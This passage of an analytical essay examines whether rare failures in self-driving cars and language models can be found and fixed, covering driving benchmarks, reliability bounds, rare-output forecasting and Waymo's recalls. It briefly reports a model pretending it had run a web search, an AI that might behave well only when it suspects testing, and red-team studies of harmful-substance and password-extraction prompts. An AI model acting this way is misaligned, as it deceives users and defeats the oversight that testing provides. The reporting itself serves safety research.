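| HiP-AD | 29.3% | 43.3% |
| SimLingo | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 21.5% | 38.9% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 15.0% | 42.0% |

All the models failed 1.5 to 2.8 times as often on the changed scenario, although they still succeeded more than half the time. One of them, PlanT 2.0, gets the exact position of everything from the simulator instead of using cameras, so its extra failures can't come from perception errors.

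The largest drop came in scenarios that required behaviour the training data rarely showed, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road, or following pedestrians who were walking in the lane. The four models' combined score, which averages driving quality and success rate, fell by 53.6% in these scenarios. In one case TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues also took a program that uses hand-written rules and exact knowledge of the scene, and extended it to handle the new scenarios. The extended program failed 3.0% of familiar routes and 4.7% of changed ones. A modest number of rules can evidently cover all these scenes, but the researchers knew in advance what the scenes would be.

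The learned models had trained on CARLA's small set of objects and scenarios, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over directly to real roads. Progress on the test has been slow. The driving model in *BLUE* (2026), which builds on SimLingo and makes better use of language, raised the success rate on changed scenarios from 55% to 59%.

Some models also fail to recognize what is wrong in a real scene. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that can interpret video on 1,709 dashcam clips of rare events in 88 categories. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the cause of the event, who was involved and when it happened. GPT-5 did best, at 46.5%, and models specially trained on driving had no clear advantage. Showing the models only the seconds that contained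 the hazard didn't help much.

GPT-5 flagged 97.8% of the clips as showing something unusual or dangerous, but every clip shows a rare event, so a model that flagged them all would have scored 100%. GPT-5 and the other models are also older than today's best. A car that mistakes a rolling tyre for an animal may still brake in time, so it doesn't always need a correct explanation.

### Recognizing a hazard and acting on it

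*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six recent driving models would respond to an obvious hazard. The researchers took thousands of real driving scenes and inserted a realistic pedestrian or stationary car, with its shadow, into the vehicle's path, leaving every other pixel unchanged. If the vehicle kept going, it would hit the object within half a second to two seconds. Any difference in the planned path between the original and edited scenes therefore had to be a response to the object.

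Four of the six models barely responded. Seeing the object raised their share of safe plans by at most 5.6 percentage points. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 did better, but even in the most favourable case 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe. These two models write out their reasoning before planning a path. For most of the inserted pedestrians, they wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but most of the paths they then planned didn't brake hard enough. A model may recognize a hazard it has rarely met without having learned how to respond to it.

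More training on ordinary driving even seemed to make one model, ReCogDrive, worse at emergencies. Theodoridis and colleagues compared three successive training stages of the model on slow-moving scenes with a stationary car two seconds ahead. From the first stage to the last, its score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but the increase in its share of safe plans from seeing the car shrank from 10.4 points to 3.3. The part of the model that produces the path also changed after the first stage, which may explain some of this decline.

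The researchers then trained ReCogDrive, starting from its middle stage, to brake for the inserted objects. They included scenes in which the object stood safely out of the way, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake whenever an object looked pasted in. The training was brief and changed only the part of the model that turns what it perceives into a path. Averaged over all warning times, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by 41.4 points after this training, compared with 0.5 points before it. The model's score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

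The new skill also carried over to unseen objects. The training scenes contained no inserted animals, but when the researchers put animals in the car's path, the gain was 28.1 points, about two-thirds of the gain for objects used in training. In 308 scenes with a real stopped vehicle ahead, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. Since the part of the model that interprets the scene hadn't changed, it must already have been detecting that something was in the way.

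This is the best direct evidence for the optimists. The researchers taught a model one response using people and cars, and the response worked for animals too. They argue that the scenes a car might meet are open-ended but require a much smaller set of behaviours, which developers can teach directly. However, their test covers only one behaviour, and the model still made unsafe plans in nearly half of the real scenes. Some of those crashes were unavoidable because the model had only half a second of warning.

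### Counting responses instead of scenes

These experiments suggest splitting the failure rate on unseen scenes into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of unseen scenes that call for a response the system has never learned. Then

$$f = r\,f_{\text{new}} + (1-r)\,f_{\text{known}},$$

where $f_{\text{new}}$ is the failure rate when the response itself is new and $f_{\text{known}}$ is the failure rate when only the scene is new. *Fail2Drive* suggests that $f_{\text{new}}$ is high for current driving models, and *ReactBench-AD* suggests that training can lower $f_{\text{known}}$ quickly, though not yet to an acceptable level. If the tail contains millions of scenes but only a few hundred responses, $r$ will soon become small and the length of the tail will matter little. If it contains millions of responses, Wentworth is right and no amount of skill at the common ones will be enough.

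Engineers could estimate $r$ by applying the Good-Turing method twice to an unselected driving log, once to the scenes and once to the responses they called for. Comparing the two estimates would show how much of the apparent tail consists of unfamiliar scenes that call for familiar responses. To exclude scenes that are strange but irrelevant, they could use the scale from *nuReasoning*, on which an AI model scores clips from 1 to 10 and gives 5 or more only to those that require a meaningful response.

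It is hard to decide when two responses are the same. Waymo's analysis of its rare clips sorts them into a few broad manoeuvres. About 30% of the clips involve turns at intersections, 10.3% lane changes and 1.7% joining a freeway, while most of the rest involve driving straight ahead. These categories are too broad, because "straight ahead" includes both ordinary driving and emergency braking. Comparing exact paths wouldn't work either, since no two would ever match.

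Waymo's rater scores suggest a workable way to test whether two scenes need the same response. Engineers could write a response as a rule, such as "stop before the object and wait until it moves", and apply it to both scenes. If raters gave the resulting path at least a 6 in each, the scenes would count as needing the same response. Koopman's two stop signs would pass this test if the rule covered only stopping, but not if it also covered when to drive on.

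The editing method from *ReactBench-AD* could measure how many features interact in driving. Engineers could add a feature, such as rain or a high-visibility vest, to many different scenes and ask experienced drivers whether the right response changes. If the feature changes the response in the same way in every scene, the car can learn its effect once. If the effect depends on what else is in the scene, engineers could edit two features at a time, then three, to find how many must be considered together.

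## Finding and fixing failures one at a time

However well a system generalizes, it will get some situations wrong. Developers usually respond by running the system, waiting for failures and repairing each one. Premise 4 is that this *find-and-fix* process removes too little of the tail. The process can only work on *systematic failures*, which happen again whenever the same type of situation comes up, because a random slip gives developers nothing specific to repair.

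### Two fleets and a billion miles

In his 2018 slides, Koopman compares two imaginary fleets that each initially meet an unsafe "surprise" about once every million miles. The surprises come in 100 equally common kinds for one fleet and 100,000 for the other. Both fleets drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix each kind of surprise as soon as it appears.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
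| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average chances to see each kind during the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds found and repaired | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Miles between surprises before the test | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises after the test | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds, the engineers make ten times as many repairs as their rivals but improve their fleet's record by 1%. Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling. He chose a billion miles because he assumes one critical mishap per 100 million miles and thinks a test should run three to ten times that distance. A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

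More driving would eventually find every kind of surprise. But for the fleet with 100,000 kinds, halving the surprise rate would take about 69 billion miles, and cutting it a hundredfold would take about 460 billion.

A company could find out early which fleet its own resembles by logging surprises for the first 100 million miles before repairing anything. Each fleet would meet about 100 surprises in that distance. With 100 kinds of surprise, about 37 would be repeats, and with 100,000 kinds there would almost certainly be none. This is the Good-Turing method applied to failures. Engineers who repair each failure immediately won't see these repeats, but they can still watch whether surprises become less frequent.

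Koopman's example makes all kinds of surprise in a fleet equally rare. A more realistic fleet might have 50 kinds that each occur once per 100 million miles and 50,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 billion. Like Koopman's, this fleet would start with one surprise per million miles. A billion miles of testing and repair would reduce that to one per two million, but another billion would barely improve it. The developers would see steady progress at first and might reasonably expect it to continue.

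### Software faults that strike once in 5,000 years

Ordinary software has the same mixture. In 1984 the IBM researcher Edward Adams analysed the bugs in the company's products and estimated that about a third of them would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing such a bug does almost nothing for any one customer. Adams found that most of the benefit of fixing bugs in advance came from fixing a relatively small number of frequent ones, which turn up early in a product's life. Once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, he thought the typical customer would do better to fix most bugs only after they caused trouble, partly because fixes introduce errors of their own.

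Adams's finding partly supports and partly undermines premise 4. Individual repairs soon stop making much difference, as Koopman says, but only because the frequent bugs have been fixed. Whether the remaining rare bugs matter depends on how many there are and how much harm each can do.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, found a limit on how much trouble the remaining bugs can cause, even if nobody knows how common each one is. Suppose a program starts with $N$ faults, and engineers repair each one the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes $\lambda$ failures per mile, on average, has a probability $e^{-\lambda T}$ of staying hidden for $T$ miles. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after $T$ miles is therefore

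$$\lambda e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The reasoning is now the same as for Berend and Kontorovich's limit on the unseen share, $K/(en)$, with faults in place of situation types. The derivative, $(1-\lambda T)e^{-\lambda T}$, is zero at $\lambda = 1/T$, where the contribution reaches its maximum of $1/(eT)$. Adding up all $N$ faults gives

$$\text{expected failure rate after } T \text{ miles} \;\le\; \frac{N}{eT}.$$

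For Koopman's fleet with 100 kinds of surprise, the bound after a billion miles is one surprise per 27 million miles. The fleet's actual rate is far lower. The bound assumes that each kind occurs at the worst possible frequency, once per billion miles, but the fleet's surprises are ten times as common and so are found and fixed sooner. With 100,000 kinds, the bound is one surprise per 27,000 miles, which is useless because the fleet started at one per million. The bound falls below the starting rate only after 37 billion miles.

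The bound shows what premise 4 requires. If the number of faults, $N$, is finite and every repair works, ten times as much driving cuts the bound on the failure rate tenfold, so find-and-fix always works eventually. It fails in practice when $N$ is so large that it would take more driving than a company can do. To guarantee at most one surprise per 100 million miles, a fleet needs up to 3.7 billion miles of testing if there are 100 kinds of fault, and up to 3.7 trillion if there are 100,000.

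The bound applies to an average, so an unlucky system can have a higher failure rate. A single fault with the worst possible frequency has a 37% chance of surviving the test, and if it does, the failure rate is $e$ times the bound. The larger problem is that the engineers need to know $N$ before testing starts. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, acknowledge that the bound becomes invalid if testing finds more than $N$ faults, and that their method has no standard way to revise the estimate. They also note that only dangerous faults matter for safety, and that these made up 3% to 10% of the total in some safety-related systems.

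### Does a deployed system have a small catalogue of failures?

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that, for language models, $N$ is unlimited in general but small in any particular job. Across all possible tasks, tools and users, new kinds of failure that need new fixes may keep appearing forever, so no finite list of fixes can cover every kind. They add that the uncovered kinds could still have a very small total probability.

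A company that uses a model for one purpose faces a narrower problem. Arbuzov and colleagues define a "deployment patch" by its tasks, data formats, users, sources of knowledge, standards for a correct answer, rules, workflow length and time period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different patch from reviewing contracts from several. The researchers argue that failures within a patch mostly belong to a short list of recurring kinds, which developers can deal with one by one. A driverless-car company does something similar when it limits the places and conditions in which its cars drive.

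Their evidence comes from about 60 earlier results. One of these, ErrorAtlas, sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and a few categories accounted for most of the failures. In another, two types of error caused 86% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Some fixes eliminate a whole category. If software blocks every output that breaks a required format, formatting errors become impossible. When models solved school mathematics problems by writing and running programs, calculation errors fell from 30% of all failures to none, and the remaining failures were mistakes of reasoning or understanding. One tool can also help with several categories. For example, running programs helps with arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates.

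The short lists may reflect how researchers label failures more than how many kinds there are. AssertionError is the most common error on HumanEval, accounting for 64% of failures. Python usually raises it when a program's answer differs from the expected one in a test, so the label mostly means "wrong answer". Thousands of unrelated misunderstandings could share it. Sorting Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise into a dozen categories, such as "misjudged an obstacle", would not make the fleet any safer. The number of labels matters less than whether one repair fixes every failure under a label. One repair method cut the share of NameError, the other common type, from 22.7% to 2.3%. But for logic errors, a study cited by Arbuzov and colleagues found that running the program and showing the model the result was "unhelpful".

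Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They distinguish the categories that researchers name from the hidden kinds of failure those categories stand for, and say that nobody has measured how well the two match.

They also assume, without deriving it, that the number of categories discovered grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed. They note that Zipf's law would imply faster, power-law growth. They estimate the growth rate from the final counts in a few studies, such as 17 categories after roughly 10,000 failures. If growth is that slow, finding five more categories takes about 15 times as many failures, and ten more takes about 220 times as many.

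A direct test of the theory would plot the number of distinct kinds of failure in one deployment against the number of cases examined, the same sort of plot that driving logs need. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, nobody has published such a curve for any catalogue of language-model errors. Most of their evidence comes from benchmarks rather than deployed products, and they have not tested the theory on agents that carry out long tasks with many tools.

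Even if they are right, a short list helps much more with ordinary quality than with safety. By their formula, developers have to fix $|C|^{1-r}$ categories, rounded up, where $|C|$ is the size of the catalogue and $r$ is the share of the original error that may remain. For a catalogue of 17, halving the error means fixing 5 categories, cutting it tenfold means fixing 13, and cutting it a hundredfold means fixing all 17. A company that needs a failure rate of one in a million can't ignore the categories at the bottom of the list.

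### Repairs that fail or cause new failures

The $N/(eT)$ bound assumes that engineers notice each failure, repair it correctly and break nothing else. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) relax part of this assumption by letting a fault cause $d$ failures on average before engineers correct it. The bound then becomes $Nd/(eT)$, so a team that takes five failures on average to fix each fault needs five times as much testing to reach the same bound.

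New faults can be included in a similar way. Suppose each repair has a probability $q$ of introducing a fault exactly as common as the one it removes. The expected number of faults left from each original one then falls as $e^{-(1-q)\lambda T}$, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{N}{e(1-q)T}.$$

If one repair in ten causes a new fault, the bound rises by only 11%, but if nine in ten do, it rises tenfold. If every repair causes a new fault, the failure rate never falls.

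Programmers can usually fix a bug by changing a few lines of code. Developers of neural networks often fix a failure by retraining the network, which can change its behaviour in any situation. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat every retraining and every change of policy as a repair, and warn that evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one. They want developers to document each change and retest whatever it affects. In the worst case, only the miles since the last update count toward $T$. A fleet facing 100 kinds of surprise that updated its software every 10 million miles could then guarantee no better than one surprise per 270,000 miles, however far it had driven in total. This is too pessimistic if old repairs mostly survive retraining, but developers have to check that they do.

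New versions can introduce new failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across those releases, which suggests that retraining rarely introduces common new failures. This is much weaker evidence about rare ones, because their check of GPT-5.4 was designed to detect new behaviours that occurred in at least about one response in 33,000. Calculator hacking persisted in GPT-5.4, at about 35 per 100,000 responses.

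Retraining can also do obvious damage. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trained small language models to be less likely to begin a reply with an offensive word. Their first attempts ruined the models' replies because they applied the safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour at the wrong point in the output. Once they moved it to the first word of the actual reply and used a gentler training method, the models answered normally.

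But a repair to a neural network can fix failures that nobody has found. When the driving model in *ReactBench-AD* learned to brake for people and cars, it also braked for animals, so one repair removed many of the $N$ faults. Bishop and Bloomfield's assumption that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged can therefore be too pessimistic for a system that generalizes. The number of repairs to a fleet doesn't show whether each one covered a single scene or thousands, so engineers have to test each repair on related cases that they did not train on.

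### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

Developers using find-and-fix can repair a failure only after it occurs. If a single occurrence would be disastrous, they need to estimate the risk in advance, and ordinary tests are too small for that. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, a test of a million prompts will probably miss a failure that one prompt in 100 million triggers, but ten billion prompts from users would trigger it about a hundred times.

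OpenAI tries to make its tests as much like real use as possible. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write one instead. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates after release. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. On average, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The largest miss was calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real product closely enough.

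In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures from near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a safe answer may have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Testers can learn more from it than from a list of passes and failures, just as they can learn more from how close a car came to a pedestrian than from the fact that it missed.

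Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm tends to follow a power law,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $c$ and $k$ that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. They justify the formula with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century.

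Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in 100 million ($10^{-8}$) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) chance. The exponent halved when the number of prompts rose tenfold, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold increase. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a chance of about 1%, the riskiest in 100,000 about 10%, and the riskiest in a million about 32%. No prompt in a test of 1,000 had more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, yet the forecast is that a user will eventually find one that often does.

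Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but some missed by so much that the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

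They also showed that many tiny risks can add up, so an attacker who sends enough prompts can be almost certain of getting a harmful answer even if no single prompt is likely to produce one.

The method has limits that matter for premise 4. Developers have to name the bad behaviour before they can measure how close the model comes to it, so a forecast can't reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a chatbot may receive billions of prompts a day. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble those in the test.

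Schwarzer and Niekum show that premise 2 applies to prompts as well as road scenes. When a test lacks a rare but risky kind of prompt, the forecast can be too low. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and about one prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, so the forecast was based on weaker attacks and was far too low for a later set of 891 prompts, which usually contained at least one. The same thing happened with real prompts flagged as toxic. For all eleven models tested, the forecast underestimated the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

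They solve this by training the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a large set of examples that includes the rare attacks, so it can make new tests more reliable but can't prepare a model for attacks that no set contains.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Engineers can find rare failures more easily by testing risky cases more often than they occur in reality, then correcting for this when estimating the failure rate, a method called *importance sampling*. If a test includes flooded roads 1,000 times as often as real driving does, each failure on a flooded road counts as a thousandth of a failure. But someone has to know beforehand that flooded roads are risky. Koopman sees the same problem with simulators and test tracks, which cover "only … things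 you have thought of".

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems reliable, wants to estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example of it. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that there may be too many possible inputs to search, and that a capable AI might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. The researchers propose looking for the internal conditions that would together produce a catastrophe. If a system would behave catastrophically only when 20 internal features were all active at once, and each was active on one input in 100, they could estimate the probability as $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$.

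That estimate depends on the features being independent. If the same unusual situation activated all 20, the probability would be one in 100, which is $10^{38}$ times as high. The independence assumption may fail in the cases that matter most, because dangerous situations are likely to activate several warning signs together.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested both approaches on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often random text would make the model choose a particular next word, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and gave each method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best. A method that modelled the network's internal signals as independent parts did worse, but still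 beat random testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces some of this method's errors to the fact that it only makes the parts uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the weaker method because searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. If a program scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random. Their test is still far from the failures that worry developers, since it used text with independently drawn words and measured only one word of output.

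## What the record of driverless cars shows

Waymo's robotaxis are a test of find-and-fix on public roads. When the company decides that its cars have a safety defect, it must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describing what went wrong and what its engineers changed. These reports help show which situations the cars fail to handle and whether the fixes last. Waymo also publishes its crash rates, which are much lower than the reports alone would suggest.

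### Fewer crashes than human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer crashes with any injury than a human benchmark, which is an estimate of how often people would have crashed if they had driven the same distance in comparable conditions.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. If human drivers would have had 200 injury crashes over a given distance, an 82% reduction would mean 36 for Waymo's cars, and random variation would typically change a count of 36 by only about 6 in either direction.

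It is harder to tell whether the two sets of miles are alike. Waymo's cars are fairly new and stay out of places and weather that the company hasn't approved, whereas human averages may include old cars, icy roads and drunk drivers. But people leave many minor collisions unreported, which makes the human rate look lower than it is. The differences in cars, conditions and drivers could shrink the gap, though to close it they would have to account for about four in five crashes in the human average.

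### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its red lights and stop arm, and to stay stopped. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on while the signals were still showing.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of "priority vehicles" such as buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident came on September 22. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14, and to no collisions. It corrected the software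 in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17.

By its own count, the Austin school district had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, when its lawyers wrote to Waymo on November 20, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place, though some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction. In one of the five, a car drove past a stopped bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children travel to and from school.

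The district also tried to help train the cars. A Waymo statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes a joint effort to collect data on the buses' light patterns in various conditions. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December. By mid-January the number of illegal passes had reached 24.

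One of the January incidents had a different cause, a human assistant's mistake. On the morning of January 12, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

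NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the failures continued for some months after the repair and then stopped, or at least stopped leading to citations.

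Stopped school buses are common on weekday mornings, and the cars had recognized them well enough to slow down or stop. The 2025 failures happened because a change to one part of the software made an old feature misfire, not because of a shortage of examples. The collection of light patterns was therefore probably aimed at a different problem from the one in the recall, though it may still have helped, since the citations eventually stopped.

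Nobody outside Waymo can say how often its cars get school buses wrong, because that depends on how many buses the cars have encountered, which isn't public. NHTSA asked for this number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). With it, investigators could compare Waymo with human drivers, who also do poorly around school buses, judging by that morning in Austin.

### A power cut and a flooded road

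On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and that they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sends a request for a human to confirm its plan first, and so many cars sent requests at once that they piled up while the cars waited.

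This long-tail failure was unusual because it arose from what all the cars did together. Individual dark traffic signals are familiar, and the cars handled most of them, but the fleet had not encountered thousands of dark signals on the same afternoon. A log of one car's individual encounters would never show that situation, however long it ran.

A flooded road is closer to what people usually mean by the long tail. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads. The failure resembled those of the driving models in *ReactBench-AD*, which often recognized a hazard but planned a path that didn't brake hard enough.

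That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop sending cars to places where fast roads were likely to flood. It recalled all 3,791 of its driverless cars and was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. A single incident prompted the recall, though floods are foreseeable. Engineers can list them as a danger without having driven through one. The hard part is teaching the car how deep is too deep, and rare experience matters for that.

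### Closed freeway lanes

Until November 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Freeways often have lanes closed for construction, and Waymo's cars kept driving into them.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars more aware of closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software either didn't recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway.

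Waymo restricted freeway driving again. On June 16 it began installing an update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be entering one. Freeway trips began resuming on June 25, and by June 29 all of its driverless cars had the new software.

From October 1 to November 6, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes. On November 6, it installed another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (November recall report, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On November 9, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives these counts from the same report. The recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles.

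California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" an imminent hazard (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every other state. Safety concerns had already stopped its freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent remedy.

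Only a failure after November 6 counts against the update Waymo made that day. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to November 5. This may be a separate incident, or one of the dates may be wrong. Waymo reported in its own filing that three entries came after the update, and the company had no reason to make its repair look worse than it was.

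The filings list 24 entries into closed lanes, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. Waymo made changes after each cluster, but the failures came back about a month after the April changes, 14 weeks after freeway trips resumed in June and three days after the November update. Closed lanes aren't rare, since anyone who drives on freeways meets them regularly. But they were new to most of Waymo's service, which had developed on city streets, and the move to freeways exposed the problem. In terms of the unseen share, a new kind of road adds types that no amount of city driving would have recorded.

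Supporters of the long-tail argument can fairly reply that "closed lane" may be a label for many situations that the software has to learn separately. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at a ramp, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones that marked a closure in the next lane. Each update may have fixed only the scenes that engineers had already seen, as the heavy-tail argument predicts. The right response to any closure is to stay out, but a car can do that only if it can tell that the lane is closed.

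Waymo could find out why its cars kept entering closed lanes by replaying all 24 incidents in simulation with its latest software. If the car still enters the lanes that were closed in the spring, the repairs never worked. If it now avoids them, the repairs worked but were too narrow to prevent the autumn incidents.

### Officers who override the rules

The other recall that Waymo filed on November 19 concerns people directing traffic by hand. A car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished installing the correction on November 6. It is too early to tell whether the correction will keep working.

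Officers direct traffic fairly often, for instance after a power cut or a big sports event. It is much less common for the officer to disappear from view at the wrong moment. Like the case of the worker with the stop sign, this is a rare combination of ordinary events. To respond correctly, the car has to remember the last signal from an officer it can no longer see.

The strangest of the November incidents involved a *traffic break*, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway with their lights on to hold back traffic while a crew clears debris or an accident. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass the officers and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a traffic break after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. A driver who has never heard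 of a traffic break can infer from the weaving police car that they should stay behind it. Waymo's software could have made a similar inference but failed to.

Hogan thinks driving is largely a social activity and that engineers will have to solve "a million more what-ifs" of this kind one at a time. He expects them to succeed, recall by recall. If there were a million, all equally rare, Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling would make that approach hopeless. But Hogan's reaction to the traffic break suggests better prospects, because one cautious habit let him handle a situation he had never met.

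### Which failures belong to the tail

| Failure | How common the situation is | What went wrong | Does it fit the long-tail argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Common | A software release made an old feature misfire; later, a human gave a wrong answer | No |
| San Francisco power cut | Rare | Too many cars asked for help at once | Yes, at the level of the fleet |
| Flooded fast road | Rare | The car detected the water but didn't stop | Yes |
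| Closed freeway lanes | Common on freeways | Expansion exposed a weakness, and repairs didn't hold | Partly, if closures differ in ways that matter |
| Officer lost from view | Rare version of a common situation | The car didn't keep to the officer's signal | Yes |
| Police traffic break | Uncommon | The car tried to pass | Yes |

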